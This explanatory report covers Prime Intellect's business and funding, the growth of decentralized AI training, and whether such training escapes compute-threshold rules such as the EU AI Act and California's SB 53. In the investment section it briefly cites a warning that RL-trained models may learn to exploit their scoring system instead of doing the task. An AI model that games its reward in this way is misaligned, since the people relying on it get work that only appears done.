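| Role of crypto | Payments and shared ownership | None mentioned |

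Both cases for investing appeal to openness and ownership, but the intended owner differs. In 2025, the public was supposed to own part of a shared system. Malik summarized the company's belief as "intelligence should be owned, not rented", which in 2026 meant that a business should own its model instead of paying an AI lab for access. A business that owns a specialized model depends less on the large labs, but people outside the business gain no stake in the model.

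The investors' main example is Ramp, a corporate credit card provider that used Lab to train a 35-billion-parameter model to find answers in spreadsheets. In the two companies' own case study, cited by Sacra, the model was 4 percent more accurate and 27 percent faster than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This supports the claim that a small trained model can beat a general one at a narrow task. It is less certain that many companies will find the effort worthwhile. Sacra warns that cheaper and more capable general models could remove the need for custom ones, and that models trained by RL may learn to exploit the scoring system instead of doing the task.

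Prime Intellect reported more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue, reached in under a year. Annualized revenue normally means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so this is about $8.3 million a month, or roughly $17,000 per customer per year. The company has not published profits or a breakdown by product. Lab had been generally available for only two months when the round was announced, so much of the revenue probably came from renting GPUs. The marketplace Harris described may therefore have contributed more to the billion-dollar valuation than the training service the new investors emphasized.

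Prime Intellect's revenue also depends on how it counts rentals. In the podcast, Weisser compared the company to Airbnb rather than a hotel because it arranged access to other people's machines. Airbnb counts only its fees as revenue, not the full price of a stay. If Prime Intellect counts the full rental price, most of that money may go to the GPU owners.

Nvidia's investment in the round is weaker evidence of independent demand than a purely financial investor's would be, because Prime Intellect lists Nvidia as a customer and relies heavily on Nvidia's chips. Weisser argued in May 2025 that Nvidia benefits from selling to many smaller cloud companies, because it then depends less on Amazon and other large companies that design their own chips.

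In October 2026 Prime Intellect bought Moondream, a startup that makes AI models for understanding images. It wanted Moondream largely for technology that makes models run faster, according to *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle* (Bishop, 2026). *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* (Palazzolo) called Prime Intellect a neocloud, a cloud provider that specializes in GPUs for AI, and described the market as very crowded. Prime Intellect's competitors in training include Thinking Machines, the company of John Schulman, who personally invested in Prime Intellect's Series A.

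### Commercial success without decentralization

The round looks like a commercial success for the investors of early 2025. The Series A valued the company at $870 million or more before the new investment. Founders Fund's gain is only on paper until it can sell, but its shares could rise in value without a token, a foundation or another decentralized training run.

The research on decentralized training helped the business. The team designed PRIME-RL, the software that coordinated INTELLECT-2, for machines that work at different speeds over unreliable connections. A version of it now runs Lab, where it keeps slow tasks from holding up the rest of the training. Harris was therefore right that the founders were solving a real technical problem, even though customers now use the software mainly on managed clusters.

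In its online portfolio, Radical Ventures still describes Prime Intellect's infrastructure as decentralized and credits it with up to 96 percent compute utilization "across networks spanning multiple continents". But in the INTELLECT-1 run, the company reached that level only when all the servers were in the United States.

The founders originally wanted independent contributors to train strong models and own them. INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 achieved part of the training aim, at modest scale and with a central team in charge. Prime Intellect has not announced any ownership stake for the people and companies that lent machines to those runs. Delangue and Patel can benefit from the company's growth because they also invested in it.

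## Whether decentralized training escapes oversight based on computing power

No known decentralized training run has been large enough to fall under the strictest compute-based rules. INTELLECT-1 used about 1/170 of the compute at which the European Union presumes a model poses a systemic risk, and the largest decentralized run with published results used about 1/20 of it. Spreading a run across many places does not reduce its total compute, but it can make the run harder for outsiders to notice and leave it unclear who is legally responsible.

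### Counting operations and monitoring sites

One of the two main forms of compute-based oversight is the compute threshold, which is a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer whose training run exceeds it takes on legal duties, such as assessing the model's risks. The run's total FLOP is the same whether the chips are in one building or on three continents.

Site monitoring depends on the chips being in one or a few places. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) put the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use. Facilities of that size are hard to hide, and few companies can afford them. When a run is spread across more sites, monitoring any one of them reveals less about it.

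Compute thresholds depend partly on monitoring. Developers normally calculate their own FLOP, and a regulator who doubts the figure needs independent evidence, which large data centers can provide. Decentralized training spreads the work across many locations, which weakens this way of checking compliance, though the threshold still applies.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes compute as useful to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training, regulators can verify it afterward, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, so the article recommends using a threshold to decide which models need closer scrutiny, and updating it over time.

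### Thresholds as of December 2026

| Rule | Training compute | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP | A model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
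| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties for large developers | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |

The European Commission set the lower EU figure in guidelines. *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, summarizes both EU figures. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the changes described in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) concern the dates for high-risk AI systems, not these figures. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now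 inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Prime Intellect had about $100 million in annualized revenue in July 2026, so it would be exempt from those duties even if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

The EU has a separate rule for developers who modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers, with legal duties of their own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Freshfields explains that if they don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

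### What the $15 million could have trained

A common estimate of pretraining compute is 6 × parameters × text tokens. For each parameter and each token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. For INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters and one trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, gives the same figure. That figure is below even the 10^23 FLOP at which the EU guidelines treat a model as general-purpose.

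Suppose Prime Intellect had spent the whole round on renting GPUs at $2 an hour, each performing 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

1. $15 million ÷ $2 = 7.5 million GPU-hours
2. 7.5 million × 3,600 = 2.7 × 10^10 GPU-seconds
3. 2.7 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just over the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The assumed speed is about 40 percent of an H100's theoretical maximum, close to the baseline in the INTELLECT-1 run. The assumed price is plausible for early 2025, when the company's marketplace charged $1.49 an hour for the newer H200. At that rate, the money would have bought about a third more GPU time.

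For a given price, the result is an upper bound, because the calculation assumes that nothing is spent on salaries, data, storage or test runs and that no GPU ever stands idle. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 GPUs for 42 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, so each GPU averaged at least 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second over the run. At that lower speed, $15 million would have bought about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

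At the ideal speed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $139 million. Even if Prime Intellect spent its entire $130 million Series A on one run, it would fall just short of California's 10^26 threshold. Kryś and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that the main startups in decentralized training had together raised about $145 million, barely enough for one run of 10^26 FLOP. Nearly all of them would therefore have had too little money to reach 10^26, wherever they put their machines.

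INTELLECT-2 is a modified version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, so the one-third rule is the relevant test. On the same assumptions, its reported cost of roughly $100,000 would buy at most 7 × 10^22 FLOP. That exceeds a third of QwQ-32B's training compute only if Alibaba trained the model on fewer than about 1.1 trillion tokens, and leading open-weight models of the time used around ten times that many. The run was almost certainly too small to make Prime Intellect a provider under this rule.

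### The largest decentralized runs

In April 2025, as the INTELLECT-2 run began, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in issue 409 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that there would be a decentralized training run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. The forecast came true by Clark's standard, which counts a run when it starts. Epoch AI reported on December 29, 2025, that a 72-billion-parameter run was under way, and the developers published the finished model, Covenant-72B, in March 2026. The blockchain company 0G cites a larger test of its training software, with 107 billion parameters, in June 2025, but that was a demonstration and not a finished model.

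The number of parameters is a poor guide to a run's legal status, however, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. The table applies the same formula to INTELLECT-1 and four other runs.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Text tokens | Approximate FLOP | Times below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 170 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 |
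| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 15,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 390 |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but was trained with by far the least compute. Its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped training after about two days to save money, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Macrocosmos rented the 48 GPUs it used in five US data centers, so the training was distributed but not decentralized.

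Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B. The organizers used the Bittensor blockchain to coordinate and reward contributors they had no reason to trust (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). A validator tested whether a contributor's update reduced the model's errors, and whether it helped more on the data assigned to that contributor than on other data. A copied update would tend to fail the second test. The model scored 67.1 on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023 and 32.7 for INTELLECT-1.

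Few individuals could have taken part, because each contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Cruz puts the cost of renting them at about $50 an hour. Pluralis-8B came much closer to a public network. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, took part over 40 days. The software gave each machine only a section of the model, so none needed enough memory for all of it. The system was 63 percent as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster.

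Covenant-72B may no longer hold the record. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the same network planned a model about 14 times larger, but no result appears to be public. Even a trillion-parameter model would need to train on about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

### Growth and the gap to the largest models

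Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in decentralized training runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 20-fold a year. The largest run still used about 1,000 times less compute than leading conventional models such as xAI's Grok 4. Training compute for those leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030.

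Its estimates draw on a review of more than 100 papers. To judge how far the growth could go, it compared decentralized training with other pools of computing power:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lend computers for protein research, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. In 100 days, that would add up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could build an AI data center capable of a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.
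- The world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and even the largest data centers held less than 2 percent of them. How much of the rest is idle and available is unknown.

From the first two comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Growth would have to slow or end sooner. The Folding@home comparison is also loose, since Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are very different kinds of computation.

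Epoch AI expects decentralized training to be limited more by the difficulty of attracting enough chips than by slow internet connections. A project would need enormous numbers of them, while the largest AI companies can build more efficient data centers of their own. Epoch AI also roughly extrapolates that a DiLoCo run across 10,000 sites would need six times the FLOP of a conventional run to produce an equally good model. The GPU shortage of 2026 makes chips harder to attract, because owners who lend them give up more rental income.

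Growth in the compute used for decentralized training may already have slowed. Covenant-72B, released about 16 months after INTELLECT-1, used eight times as much compute, or roughly fivefold growth a year. At that rate, decentralized training would grow as fast as training for the most advanced models, but the gap would not narrow. But two runs are weak evidence for a trend, and a single large project could change it.

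Decentralized training is much closer to the legal thresholds than to the frontier, because the thresholds stay fixed while the largest models keep growing. Starting from Covenant-72B, a decentralized run would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the spring of 2027 if training compute grew 20-fold a year, or in early 2028 if it grew fivefold. The EU may therefore have to apply its systemic-risk rules to a decentralized project long before one rivals the leading companies.

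### Whether governments could still find large runs

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the danger to oversight is exaggerated. They say only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments can track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of compute.

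This is convincing for Microsoft or Google, but Clark was concerned about "loose federations of organizations". Clark wrote that much AI policy assumes that only a few organizations can gather enough compute to build powerful systems, and that these federations could join them if decentralized training produced good models. By March 2026 Clark was more cautious about how soon that might happen. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark contrasted the perhaps 160 chips that Covenant-72B had used at a time with the tens or hundreds of thousands used to train a frontier model.

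Transformer also quoted Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, warning that the effects of RL were still poorly understood. RL needs less communication between machines, so a shift toward it could make large facilities less necessary. INTELLECT-2 partly supports this, but it depended on a central cluster and on QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had presumably pretrained in large data centers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. It cites a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling computing infrastructure in general. That objection is stronger against controls on all AI training than against a rule for runs above 10^25 FLOP, which needs to cover only projects that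 spend millions of dollars on compute.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that determined developers could use distributed training to get around current rules, and that regulators will need to combine chip tracking, inspections and whistleblower protection.

### Whether FLOP is still the right measure

Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds were already a poor long-term tool and that decentralized training would weaken them further. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold applies to more small developers. Raising the threshold lets capable models fall below it, because developers also learn to get more from the same compute. Ball noted that 18 months after GPT-4's release, some models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key tests.

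These two objections apply equally to training in a single data center. Ball's other point, about decentralized training, mainly concerns proposals that would make each data center identify its large customers, since each center might host only part of a run. It applies less to the EU threshold, which is based on a model's cumulative compute. Ball also used "decentralized" for any training across several data centers and considered a Folding@home-style network of personal devices unlikely.

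The efficiency objection is the more serious one for the EU. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Over 30 months, that is a factor of ten, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one that needed 10^25 at the start. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A later decentralized model could therefore gain the abilities the threshold was meant to catch without reaching it. So could a conventional model, which is one reason the article recommends that governments keep updating their thresholds.

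### Whether regulation would drive compute elsewhere

Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution that trying to regulate compute was "extremely naive" and also extremely dangerous. He argued that compute would move to countries that are harder to observe, much as Bitcoin mining moved when China banned it, and that dangerous developers would ignore the rules that responsible ones followed. He called the EU AI Act one of the worst policy ideas for Europe. He also thought closed models should face stricter rules than open-source models because outsiders cannot inspect the closed ones.

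Weisser's argument is strongest against a country that acts alone and regulates the hardware on its territory. The EU's rules for general-purpose models instead apply to companies that offer models in the EU, so a developer cannot avoid them by training in Malaysia. But they are difficult to enforce against someone who publishes an open-weight model anonymously and earns nothing from it in Europe.

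Prime Intellect also has a financial interest in the question because it earns money by renting out compute in many countries. Weisser's argument could still be right, but compute remains important even with the low-communication methods his company uses. Kryś and colleagues point out that these methods change how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need. They expect export controls on chips to remain relevant and the largest cloud companies to stay in the lead.

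### Who is responsible for a shared model

Kryś and colleagues argue that policymakers should treat distributed and decentralized training as separate problems. Regulators know whom to hold responsible when one company trains a model across several of its own data centers, but a network of volunteers without a coordinator has no obvious person to question, fine or order to stop. The difficulty would be greatest if the network also ran the finished model, because no single operator could then switch it off.

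Freshfields explains that under the EU rules, the provider of a jointly developed model is usually whoever coordinates the group, although it can be the group itself. This rule works reasonably well for the projects so far. Prime Intellect organized the INTELLECT runs. Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, hosted services for its run, and a central program called the Authorizer decided which machines could join. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralized yet.

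According to BlockEden.xyz, Covenant AI left the part of the Bittensor network where it had trained Covenant-72B, and the remaining participants renamed that part of the network and planned the trillion-parameter run without the company. If a coordinator can leave in the middle of a project, it may be unclear who must calculate the total FLOP, assess the model's risks and answer the Commission's questions.

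During Pluralis Research's run, no contributor held the complete model, and the company wants to make it impossible for any of them to extract one, so that the model's value stays with the network. This could give contributors the kind of shared ownership that Prime Intellect's founders promised, but it could also make it harder for the Commission to examine such a model, unless the network gave it access.
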